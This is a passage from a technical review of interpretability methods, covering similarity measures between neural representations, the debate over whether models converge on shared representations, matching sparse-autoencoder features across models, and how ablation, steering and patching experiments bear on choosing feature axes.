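*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* reports a similar experiment. CKA fell as the researchers made larger changes that kept the classes separable, while a measure they proposed stayed stable. This comparison deserves some caution because the researchers chose a test that suited their own measure. Whether CKA's fall is an error also depends on the question, since someone looking for unusual inputs would want the score to respond to ten extreme ones.

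### Does any measure win a broad comparison?

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) used their benchmark, *ReSi*, to compare 24 similarity measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets, covering text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). They ran six tests. Two checked whether the scores followed differences in accuracy or in individual outputs. Three checked whether the scores could group models with the same kind of training, and the last checked whether nearby layers scored as more similar than distant ones.

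The table gives the results for BERT on film reviews. Jaccard similarity is the overlap of nearest neighbours that Cain used for image classifiers.

| Test | CKA | Procrustes | Projection-weighted CCA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows differences in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.33 | 0.17 |
| Follows differences in outputs | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.32 | 0.54 |
| Groups models by how many training labels were random | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
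| Groups models by their reliance on a planted shortcut | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Groups models by how much the training data was altered | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Orders layers by distance | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The first two rows and the last row are rank correlations. The other three rows measure how well the scores pick out pairs from the same group, where 1 is perfect. Guessing gives about 0.44 with two groups of five models and less with more groups, so several of these values are unimpressive.

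Projection-weighted CCA ordered BERT's layers perfectly but was the worst of these four measures in every other test. A researcher who had validated the measures only on that first test would have chosen it. It ordered layers poorly in ResNet18, an image network, where it scored 0.11.

No measure was best overall. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity did best for vision, and nearest-neighbour measures in general did well for graphs. Procrustes was consistently in the top half.

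Scores also varied between versions of the same measure. Klabunde and colleagues tested two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they first scale each representation to the same total size. In the random-label test on BERT, the version with scaling scored 0.49 and the version without it scored 0.86. In the output test on one graph network, the version with scaling did better, scoring 0.63 against −0.18. A paper that reports only "Procrustes distance" therefore omits a choice that can substantially change the result.

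The benchmark tests only classifiers and, except when ordering layers, uses only their last hidden layer. Klabunde and colleagues also note that they can't fully control what a model learns, so two models with the same training may differ internally in ways that a good measure should detect.

### Are models converging on a shared representation?

The choice of similarity measure has been decisive in a dispute about whether different networks come to represent the world in the same way. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations approach a common statistical model of reality, even when one model learned from images and another from text.

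To test this, they gave 1,024 images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. They scored pairs of models mainly by mutual nearest neighbours, which here measures how much an image's ten nearest images in the vision model overlap with its caption's ten nearest captions in the language model. More capable language models tended to score higher.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the analysis on 204 pairs of models. They identified two reasons why larger models can score higher without being more alike:

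- **Width.** Wider layers raise the CKA expected by chance, the inflation described in the previous section. With 1,024 inputs and equal variance in every direction, a vision layer with 1,024 coordinates would score about 0.58 against an unrelated language layer with 2,048 coordinates and 0.67 against one with 8,192.
- **Depth.** Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so the highest score is greater by chance alone. With independent, normally distributed scores, the maximum is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 pairs and 3.2 for 1,000. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which makes the real effect smaller.

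To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image, recorded the highest score each time, and counted only the part of the real score above nearly all the shuffled ones. They then correlated the scores with the language models' capability:

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
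| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Mutual nearest neighbours hardly changed because the overlap expected by chance is about 1% (10/1,023) however wide the models are. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the overall arrangement of the inputs. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

The positive half of this conclusion has better support than the negative half. The study used only twelve language models, and a correlation over twelve points must reach about 0.58 to pass the usual 5% significance test. The corrected values for CKA and Procrustes are therefore compatible with either a weak trend or no trend. Some models also had eight times as many coordinates as there were inputs, which makes it hard to distinguish real similarity from chance using a global measure. Gröger and colleagues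 claim only that evidence for global convergence is lacking, not that they have ruled it out.

### How many neighbours, out of how many inputs?

The result for nearest neighbours depends on dataset size. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the number of inputs from 1,024 to millions. Agreement between image and text models dropped when the number of neighbours was small and fixed, but stayed stable when it was kept at 1% of the inputs.

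A photograph of a dog on a beach illustrates why. Among 1,024 images, its nearest neighbours may be the other dogs, and its caption's nearest neighbours may be the other dog captions. Millions of images include thousands of dogs, and the nearest ones may share a pose or lighting that no caption mentions. The models can then both group dogs together but differ in which dogs they place closest together.

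*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the drop is at least partly an effect of scale. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 inputs but only 0.001% of a million, so the larger test requires much finer agreement. This is correct, but scale probably isn't the whole explanation, because *Back into Plato's Cave* also found that agreement between models of the same modality stayed stable as the dataset grew, even with a fixed number of neighbours. Two vision models can therefore agree on fine distinctions that a vision model and a language model don't share.

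### Is the shared structure only local?

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that Gröger and colleagues' comparison changed two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each model, it links all the inputs into a single tree with the smallest total length, then counts the links the two models' trees share.

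After the same correction for chance, all 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than expected, and agreement generally rose with model size. The new score and mutual nearest neighbours ranked the pairs in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.968). You et al. conclude that convergence isn't limited to local neighbourhoods.

However, the global measure from You and colleagues is more local than its name suggests. If no two distances are equal, the shortest tree connecting the inputs always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. At most two inputs can share such a link, so these links make up at least half the tree, and a strong correlation with a nearest-neighbour measure is unsurprising. Scoring the longer links separately would test global structure better, because they join distant groups of inputs.

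Their other, more informative result comes from weighting each shared neighbour or link from 0 to 1 by how closely the two models agreed on its length. With the mildest setting, a 10% difference in length gives a weight of 0.91, and the local and global scores fell to 86% and 83% of their original values. With a stricter setting, the same difference gives a weight of 0.39, and the scores fell to 39% and 35%.

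Some of this fall is automatic, because stricter weights can only lower a score. But as You and colleagues made the weights stricter, scores also rose less with model size on both measures. Larger models thus seem to be more alike in which inputs they group together, but not correspondingly more alike in how far apart they place those inputs.

### Should we expect one measure to win?

Klabunde and colleagues argue that researchers should choose a measure to suit the task, because representations can be alike in some ways but not others. *From Plato to Aristotle* treats disagreement between measures as informative, and describes what two models share by the set of criteria they satisfy. Bo and colleagues' results give this view some support. Soft matching was best at telling architectures apart, but architecture hardly affected the networks' behaviour, so soft matching would be a good choice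 for studying architecture and a poor one for predicting behaviour.

But researchers can also use a measure for a purpose it doesn't suit. Neuroscientists often take a good linear fit between a network and a brain area as a sign that the two perform similar functions, but Bo and colleagues found that linear regression scores were only weakly related to behaviour. A high CKA is poor evidence that two layers contain the same task information, though CKA is useful for other questions, because Ding and colleagues and Cloos and colleagues both found high scores where some of that information was missing.

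The dispute over convergence involves both a measurement error and a real difference in what the measures compare. Part of the rise in uncorrected CKA was an error, because unrelated representations also score higher when they are wider. The real difference is that some measures compare neighbours and others compare distances. Finding the right caption for an image requires only that neighbours match across the two models, while using a rotation to carry a direction from one model to another also requires distances to match.

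## Can features be matched between models by comparing directions?

We can use a rotation to map a direction from model A to model B only if we know which rotation connects the two models. Otherwise, the cosine between a direction in A and a direction in B has no fixed meaning.

Suppose models A and B both have a sentiment direction at (1, 0) in their residual streams, so the cosine between the two directions is 1. If B's stream is rotated by 90 degrees and its weights are adjusted to compensate, B's outputs stay the same, but its sentiment direction moves to (0, 1) and the cosine falls to 0. Other rotations can give any cosine between −1 and 1. Separately trained models start from different random weights, and nothing in training ties coordinate 17 in one to coordinate 17 in the other. If the models have different widths, the cosine is undefined.

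### Two dictionaries for one model

Cosine similarities between the feature directions of two SAEs are meaningful when both were trained on the same layer of one model, since both use that layer's coordinates. An SAE's encoder computes how strongly each feature fires on an activation, and its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by that strength and adds up the results. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* compares decoder directions to judge whether a larger SAE's features are new or resemble those of a smaller one.

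Even here, many features have no match. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. On a layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, only 30% of the features appeared in both. Their main experiments used Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with 32,768 features per SAE and 8 billion tokens of text. They counted shared features as follows:

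1. Pair the features one to one so that the average cosine between decoder directions is as high as possible.
2. Make a second pairing in the same way from the encoder directions.
3. Count a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

By this rule, 42% of features were shared. Chance can't explain those matches, because the best match for a given direction among *N* unrelated directions in *d* dimensions has an expected cosine of at most about √(2 ln *N* / *d*), which is 0.16 here. In one comparison by EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, over 30% of features remained unshared even when the only requirement was that the two pairings agree, so the threshold isn't the main reason for the low share.

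Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs, and about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. SAEs shared more features when they were smaller or trained for longer. They also shared more when trained with a penalty on the total firing strength of the features than when they were of the newer TopK kind, which keeps only the *k* strongest features for each input. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features appeared in both SAEs being compared. A feature with no match in a second model is weak evidence that the models differ, because it might also be missing from a second SAE trained on the first model.

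### Three ways to compare separate models

The first way is to compare when features fire. A researcher runs the same text through both models, records how strongly each feature fires on every token, and pairs the features whose strengths correlate best. These strengths are single numbers, so they don't depend on either model's axes. Rare features need a lot of text, though. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about twice in 22,500 tokens, too few for a reliable correlation. Two features can also fire together and still affect later layers differently.

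Another way is to align the models before taking cosines:

1. Run the same inputs through both models and subtract each model's mean activation.
2. Find the Procrustes rotation that brings B's activations closest to A's.
3. Apply the rotation to the direction from B, then take its cosine with the direction from A.
4. Check the rotation on inputs that weren't used to fit it.

The last step matters because a rotation in many dimensions can fit noise. With 100 inputs and 512 coordinates, two sets of unrelated random activations have a Procrustes similarity of about 0.95 after the best rotation.

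The third way replaces the coordinates altogether. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe each input by its similarity to a fixed list of other inputs, called anchors. If the anchors have activations *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, an input with activation *x* becomes the list

*r* = [cos(*x*, *a*₁), …, cos(*x*, *a*ₖ)]

For example, suppose model A has anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and an input at (0.8, 0.6). The input's list of cosines with the anchors is then (0.8, 0.6). Model B is the same model rotated by 90 degrees, so its anchors are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the input is at (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine between the input's activations in the two models is 0, but its list in B is also (0.8, 0.6). A researcher can also describe a feature by its direction's cosines with the anchors, even if the models have different widths.

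According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, this allows researchers to join the first part of one model to the last part of another without further training. It can work across languages if the anchors are translations of each other. But the list depends on which anchors the researcher picks. If all the anchors were film reviews that differed only in sentiment, the list would contain no information about a formality direction perpendicular to them. The list also depends on the choice of cosine similarity, which doesn't change when the space is rotated but can change when it is stretched unevenly. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) addresses both choices.

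### Do matched features form the same pattern?

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether features that fire together are also arranged alike in their two models. They compared SAEs from several pairs of language models:

1. Pair each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose firing correlates with it best.
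2. Drop pairs that fire mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose top five tokens have no keyword in common, and pairs that share a partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs survive.
3. Reorder the two decoder matrices so that matched features are in the same row.
4. Compare the matrices with SVCCA and RSA, treating features as the rows instead of inputs.
5. Repeat with random pairings to see what chance would give.

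Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was only 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Lan and colleagues also ran the comparison on groups of features about one subject. These are the SVCCA scores between Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, with a last column that gives 0.8/√*n* for *n* features:

| Subject | Features | Matched pairs | Random pairs | 0.8/√*n* |
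|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The matched pairs clearly beat chance, so features paired by their firing also have related geometry in the two models. But the SVCCA scores probably compare only one component from each SAE, rather than several. The random scores almost equal the last column, which is the average size of the correlation between two unrelated lists of *n* numbers, and averaging several canonical correlations would give higher scores. If so, 0.70 means that the features line up similarly along one dominant direction in each model, and is little evidence about the rest of the space. The low RSA score, which uses all the distances between features, is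 consistent with this.

The scores also cover only the pairs left after filtering, and Lan and colleagues report that removing the punctuation and padding pairs raised the scores significantly.

### Can a rotation carry an SAE to another model?

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested Procrustes alignment on nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random seeds. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been through peer review. McCann took an SAE trained on one copy, applied it to the residual streams of the others, and measured the variance explained. This is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for predicting the mean activation every time, and negative for anything worse. McCann also checked whether each of the SAE's features fired on the same tokens in both copies. The ranges cover different layers:

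| Test | Without rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation in firing | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

From layer 2 onward (counting from 0), reconstruction without the rotation was worse than predicting the mean. This is good evidence that a direction from one copy can't be used unchanged in another. Coordinates can also drift within a single training run. McCann applied an SAE across two checkpoints of one copy, from steps 3,000 and 143,000, and the variance explained was −0.86 before rotation and 0.73 after. The average cosine between a direction and its rotated version was about 0.72, which corresponds to roughly 44 degrees. This result comes from one pair of checkpoints at one layer, and McCann treats it as the least certain.

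The correlations in firing are better evidence of whether the copies share features than the recovery in reconstruction is. McCann's post *Features of SAEs are universal* also reports that, in a small transformer McCann trained to match brackets, the SAEs explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. An SAE that reconstructs noise this well mainly needs the variance to lie in the right directions, so a rotation that lined up the principal components of two models might restore reconstruction even if their features were different. The correlations show that the rotation recovers part of what the copies share, but most features still fire quite differently in most layers.

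### Why the raw match is hard to believe

McCann also reports that the decoder directions of separately trained SAEs match without rotation. In the middle layers of Pythia-70m, the best matches had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, and at least 99% of features had a match above 0.5. McCann concludes that the decoder directions match across copies, while the encoders read from rotated coordinates.

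These findings are hard to reconcile. If two copies differ by a random rotation, a feature's direction in one is unrelated to every direction in the other. With 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, the formula above gives an average best match of at most 0.18, and a closer estimate is 0.16. The proposed explanation doesn't resolve the conflict, because an SAE's encoder and decoder work in the same coordinates, so rotating the activations rotates both the encoder's input and the decoder's target output. If the raw directions did match at 0.92, applying the random rotation that makes the SAE work would destroy the match.

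The most likely explanation is that the match comes from the SAEs, not from the models. If McCann started every SAE from the same random weights, and training moved the decoder directions only a little, those directions would be similar across SAEs whatever the models had learned. This is an inference, because McCann doesn't say how the SAEs were initialised. It is plausible because McCann trained them on only 65,536 tokens, about 120,000 times fewer than Paulo and Belrose used.

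Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the good matches another study found between SAEs on adjacent layers depend on this shared seed. For McCann's SAEs, comparing each decoder before and after training would show how far its directions moved. Retraining each SAE with a different seed would be more decisive, because if shared initialisation caused the raw match, it should then fall to about 0.16.

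McCann presents high cosine similarity between decoder directions as the standard evidence that models share features, and cites Lan and colleagues as one example. But Lan and colleagues matched features by how they fired, then compared them using measures that rotation doesn't affect. They couldn't have used raw cosines for most of their model pairs, because the models had different widths.

### Is the rotation random?

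McCann also makes the strong claim that the fitted rotations are indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. The tests of this claim are weaker than they appear, though it is plausible even without data because random starting weights favour no direction.

One test measures how far the rotation matrix is from the identity matrix, using the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. A random rotation in 512 dimensions gives about 32.00, and McCann found an average of 31.99. If the ten directions with the most variance had been identical in both copies and the rest random, the distance would have been about 31.7. The result therefore counts against shared coordinates, though it doesn't rule out other kinds of structure.

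The second test compares the rotation's eigenvalues, which are points on a circle, with those of random rotations. Both sets are spread almost evenly, and a statistical test found no difference (*p* = 1.000). But the non-random matrix that moves each coordinate to the next place, and the last to the first, has perfectly even eigenvalues and a distance of exactly 32. McCann also shows that the fitted rotations aren't close to any reordering of the coordinates. However, the same shift along a different set of perpendicular axes would pass that check too, and changing the axes doesn't change the eigenvalues.

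The Procrustes fit also constrains low-variance directions only weakly, because it minimizes the total squared distance between activations. A direction with a hundredth of the typical spread has about a ten-thousandth of the influence on the fit, so sampling noise or real differences between the models can largely determine where the rotation sends it. Both tests count all 512 dimensions equally, so much of the apparent randomness could come from parts of the rotation that the data hardly constrain. Fitting the rotation separately on two halves of the text would show which directions it determines reliably, and only those can support a claim about how the models are related.

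McCann recommends rotating a steering vector before using it in another model, but the experiments on Pythia-70m tested only unrotated vectors. These changed the other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure captures only the size of the change, so it can't show that the effect reversed. Repeating the experiment with rotated vectors and checking whether they change behaviour as intended would test the alignment more directly than reconstruction does.

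## Do interventions settle which axis is the right one?

A network's behaviour doesn't depend on which axes a researcher uses to describe its activations, so testing how interventions change that behaviour might help researchers choose between axes. Suppose a researcher calls a direction "sentiment" and predicts that moving activations along it will make a model's text more positive. If the text does become more positive, moving activations along that direction affects the model's output. A correlation can't show this, because activations can vary with sentiment along a direction that has no effect on later layers.

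Researchers intervene in three main ways. Ablation removes an activation's component along a direction, steering adds a vector to the activation, and patching replaces the component with its value from another input. A successful intervention shows that a direction has an effect, but a direction 30 degrees away might also have worked.

### Removing a plane or removing one axis

Ablating a whole plane changes an activation *x* to *x* − *Px*, where *P* is the orthogonal projection onto the plane. Since *P* is the same for every pair of perpendicular axes in the plane, the result can't be evidence for one pair over another.

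The effect of ablating one axis depends on where the axis points. Suppose activations vary equally in every direction of a plane, and later layers use the plane only through the activation's dot product with one direction *w* in it. Removing an axis at an angle *t* from *w* leaves a fraction sin² *t* of the variance in that dot product, which is none at 0 degrees, half at 45 and all at 90. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, the direction of PC1 in their plane is nearly arbitrary, so one researcher might find PC1 essential and another find it irrelevant. In a ten-dimensional subspace, removing a random axis leaves 90% of the variance on average, so finding little effect from ablating one axis is weak evidence that the subspace is unimportant.

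The same rule holds for patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, patch a subspace from input A into input B with the formula *x*_B + *P*(*x*_A − *x*_B), where *P* is the projector onto the subspace and doesn't depend on which axes are chosen within it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a subspace whose patching changes the output as intended. *RAVEL* (2024) describes the original version of DAS as learning a rotation of the whole representation and patching the first *k* of the new axes. Rotating those *k* axes among themselves doesn't change the patch, so DAS with *k* = 2 can find a plane but can't choose axes within it.

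### Steering at other angles

Suppose a plane controls both sentiment and formality, and a step of length 1 at angle *t* changes sentiment by cos *t* and formality by sin *t*.

| Angle of the step | Change in sentiment | Change in formality |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0 |
| 15° | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 90° | 0 | 1.00 |

A researcher who measured only sentiment would probably count the first four rows as successes. But two-thirds of all axes in the plane have at least half the maximum effect on sentiment. For example, Sun and colleagues' arousal axis changed the emotional intensity of generated text, but an axis 30 degrees away might have worked almost as well.

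A better experiment would measure the effect at many angles:

1. Fix the plane and the length of the step, and state whether the scores were on their original scale or had equal variance.
2. Steer at every 15 degrees around the full circle, since opposite steps may not have opposite effects.
3. At each angle, measure the intended property, other properties that the plane might control, and the fluency of the text.
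4. Repeat with shorter and longer steps, because a long step can damage the text or push an effect to its limit.

The results could still support two different axes. Suppose a step's effect on sentiment is its dot product with a unit vector at 0 degrees, and its effect on formality is its dot product with one at 60 degrees. A unit step at 0 degrees has the strongest effect on sentiment, but it also changes formality by 0.50. A unit step at −30 degrees leaves formality unchanged and still changes sentiment by 0.87. Either direction could reasonably be called the sentiment axis.

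One advantage of the second choice is that a step that leaves formality unchanged does so in any coordinates, whereas stretching the coordinates can change which step has the strongest effect for its length. The choice still depends on which side effect the researcher wants to avoid. In a space of *d* dimensions, determining an axis this way takes *d* − 1 independent side effects.

### The subspace patching illusion

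Makelov and colleagues found, more surprisingly, that patching one axis can succeed even when patching the plane that contains it does nothing. They illustrate this with a network that has three hidden neurons. For an input *x*, the neurons have values (*x*, 0, *x*) and output weights 0, 2 and 1, so the output is *x*.

The third neuron carries the input to the output. The first is causally disconnected, because changing it never affects the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every input. Here is what happens when we run the network on the input 1 and patch in values from the input 5:

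| What we patch | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second neurons together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the difference between the inputs comes from the first neuron, but the patch writes half of it to the second neuron, which counts double in the output. The patch creates a route to the output that the network doesn't use on any normal input.

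Makelov and colleagues also prove that the effect of such a mixture is proportional to cos α sin α, where α is the mixture's angle from the disconnected direction, so it is zero along both neuron axes and greatest halfway between them. Patching along the other diagonal, (0.71, −0.71, 0), changes the output to −3, an equal effect in the opposite direction. The two effects cancel when we patch the whole plane.

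It is tempting to conclude that the third neuron is the right axis and the diagonal is an illusion. But an appendix to the paper describes the same network in rotated axes, and the directions change roles:

| Role | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the input to the output | (0, 0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| Disconnected | (1, 0, 0) | (−0.41, 0.41, −0.82) |
| Dormant | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.58, 0.58, 0.58) |

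All the directions in the table are in the original coordinates. In the rotated description, the diagonal carries the input, and the third neuron is a mixture of the new disconnected and dormant directions. The network is the same under both descriptions, so we can't use its behaviour to decide which one is correct. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network and say the distinction there is artificial.

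### Does the illusion occur in GPT-2?

Their case for real models rests mainly on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and a task about names. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model should predict "Mary" as the next word. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier found that parts of layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name to the residual stream, and that later layers use it to pick the other name. Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from the layer-8 MLP, a block of 3,072 neurons that also writes to the stream.

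Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the MLP's neurons and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one in the model's output. At 100% the two names are tied on average, and above 100% the wrong name is ahead.

| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
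|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

The MLP's output has only 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions feeding its output weights have no effect on it. Removing the part of the MLP direction that lies in those dimensions eliminated most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer. This resembles the toy diagonal. The residual-stream direction passed both checks, although its disconnected part is harder to define because later layers together read every dimension of the stream. The researchers defined it using only the three attention heads most responsible for picking the name.

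They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, and DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is good evidence that a successful patch doesn't show what a layer has learned.

### Is "illusion" the right word?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, call these directions discoveries about distributed representations. Inputs naturally vary along directions that have no effect through the next weights, so they see no reason why a faithful direction should exclude such variation. To show that the test of removing the disconnected part can fail, they apply it to the third neuron of the toy network. This leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the original effect, so the test rejects the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful.

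However, the 20% depends on the vector's length. The patching formula assumes a vector of length 1, and this one has length 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, the patch gives 5 again. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss.

Even with the correction, this test can't identify a uniquely faithful axis in the toy network, so Wu and colleagues' broader point holds there. The network has a single output, so the readable part of every direction lies along the same line, and the illusory diagonal also passes after rescaling. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the third neuron.

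The two sides disagree about what follows for real models. Wu and colleagues think a network can have several correct causal explanations, while Makelov and colleagues think the boundaries between components make some explanations better than others. In GPT-2, the suspicious direction would become an ordinary signal only on axes that mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, although these parts seem to do different jobs. Makelov and colleagues also expect similar directions in every MLP between two components that communicate through the stream, and they think it unlikely that all those layers contain strong signals that happen to cancel.

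Makelov and colleagues make the better case about where GPT-2 processes the names, particularly given the result with random weights. Wu and colleagues' own experiments also found the position signal mainly in the residual stream. But a preference for component boundaries doesn't help us choose between two axes inside one component, which is the usual problem with PCA.

Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, because it fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction fitted this way may only overwrite one answer with the other. The experiment on names doesn't have this weakness because it used new names and sentence templates for testing.

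### Neurons or principal components?

In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an influential early image classifier. They measured how much ablating each set of axes affected the network and how much of the activation variance each set explained, and they also ran a user study. The most important components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than the most important neurons.

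The variance comparison was certain to favor PCA, because its first *k* components explain at least as much variance as any other *k* perpendicular directions. The ablation and the user study are more informative. But removing several leading components together removes the subspace they span, so it can't show that each component is a meaningful axis.

An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), gives a reason for doubt. The researchers built 28 artificial edge detectors that differed in three known properties: the frequency, angle and phase of the edges they responded to most strongly. PCA found frequency and phase but missed angle, while ICA found all three. The researchers judged which properties each method had found by looking at generated images, and they acknowledge that people tend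 to see the properties they expect.

These results don't mean that neuron axes are arbitrary. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) found that randomly rotating an image network's units made them less interpretable, and Godfrey and colleagues found the same for ResNet-50. PCA can still do better than the neurons because, unlike a random rotation, it fits its axes to the data.

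### How well do PCA directions steer?

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested directions for 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, it fitted directions to 144 example texts, then measured how well each direction detected the concept in new texts and how well it steered the model. A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one makes the score zero.

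| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference in means subtracts one average activation from another, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did for sycophancy. ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, trains one direction for both tasks. The first principal component did far worse on both tasks than these supervised directions.

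The reason is probably that a concept need not be the largest source of variation, which is what PC1 captures. Wu and colleagues ran PCA only on texts containing the concept, so PC1 shows how those texts differ from one another, not what they have in common. That choice may have contributed, but including the other texts made no significant difference. The arbitrary sign of a component may also matter. If PC1 points away from the concept, its detection score falls below 0.5, even if the axis separates the texts well.

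The linear classifier was almost the best at detection, yet it steered slightly worse than PCA. Detecting and steering can require different directions even in a simple case. Suppose a concept shifts the average activation by (1, 1), and the remaining variation is Gaussian and independent in each coordinate, with variance 1 in the first and 9 in the second. The difference in means points at 45 degrees, while the best linear classifier points at about 6 degrees because it gives less weight to the noisier coordinate. The first direction shows how the concept shifts the average activation and the second best detects the concept, so a concept may not have a single correct axis.

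*AXBENCH* compares methods fairly by choosing the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept, then scoring that strength on separate instructions. Because it varies the strength along each direction and not the angle, it can show that one direction steers better than another, but not how quickly the effect falls as a direction rotates.

### The choice of outcome score

Even with the axis fixed, an intervention's apparent importance depends on how we measure its effect. A language model gives each possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. Three common measures of a patch are:

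- the fall in the logit difference between the correct word and one alternative, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities;
- the fall in the correct word's probability;
- the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the change in the whole distribution. It is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all words, where *p* is a word's original probability and *q* its probability after the patch.

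Suppose a model originally gives "Mary" a probability of 0.60, "John" 0.10, "the" 0.29 and "a" 0.01. Patching three different attention heads could have these effects:

| Patched head | Mary, John, the, a | Fall in logit difference | Fall in probability of "Mary" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.29, 0.01 | 1.50 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Head 2 | 0.30, 0.05, 0.64, 0.01 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
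| Head 3 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.01, 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |

Each head ranks first on one measure. Head 1 affects the choice between the names, head 2 affects whether the model says a name at all, and head 3 affects only which article it might use instead. The logit difference is the most relevant measure of how the model chooses between Mary and John, but it would miss the other two heads. Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda found in 2023 that the choice of measure can change which components seem important.

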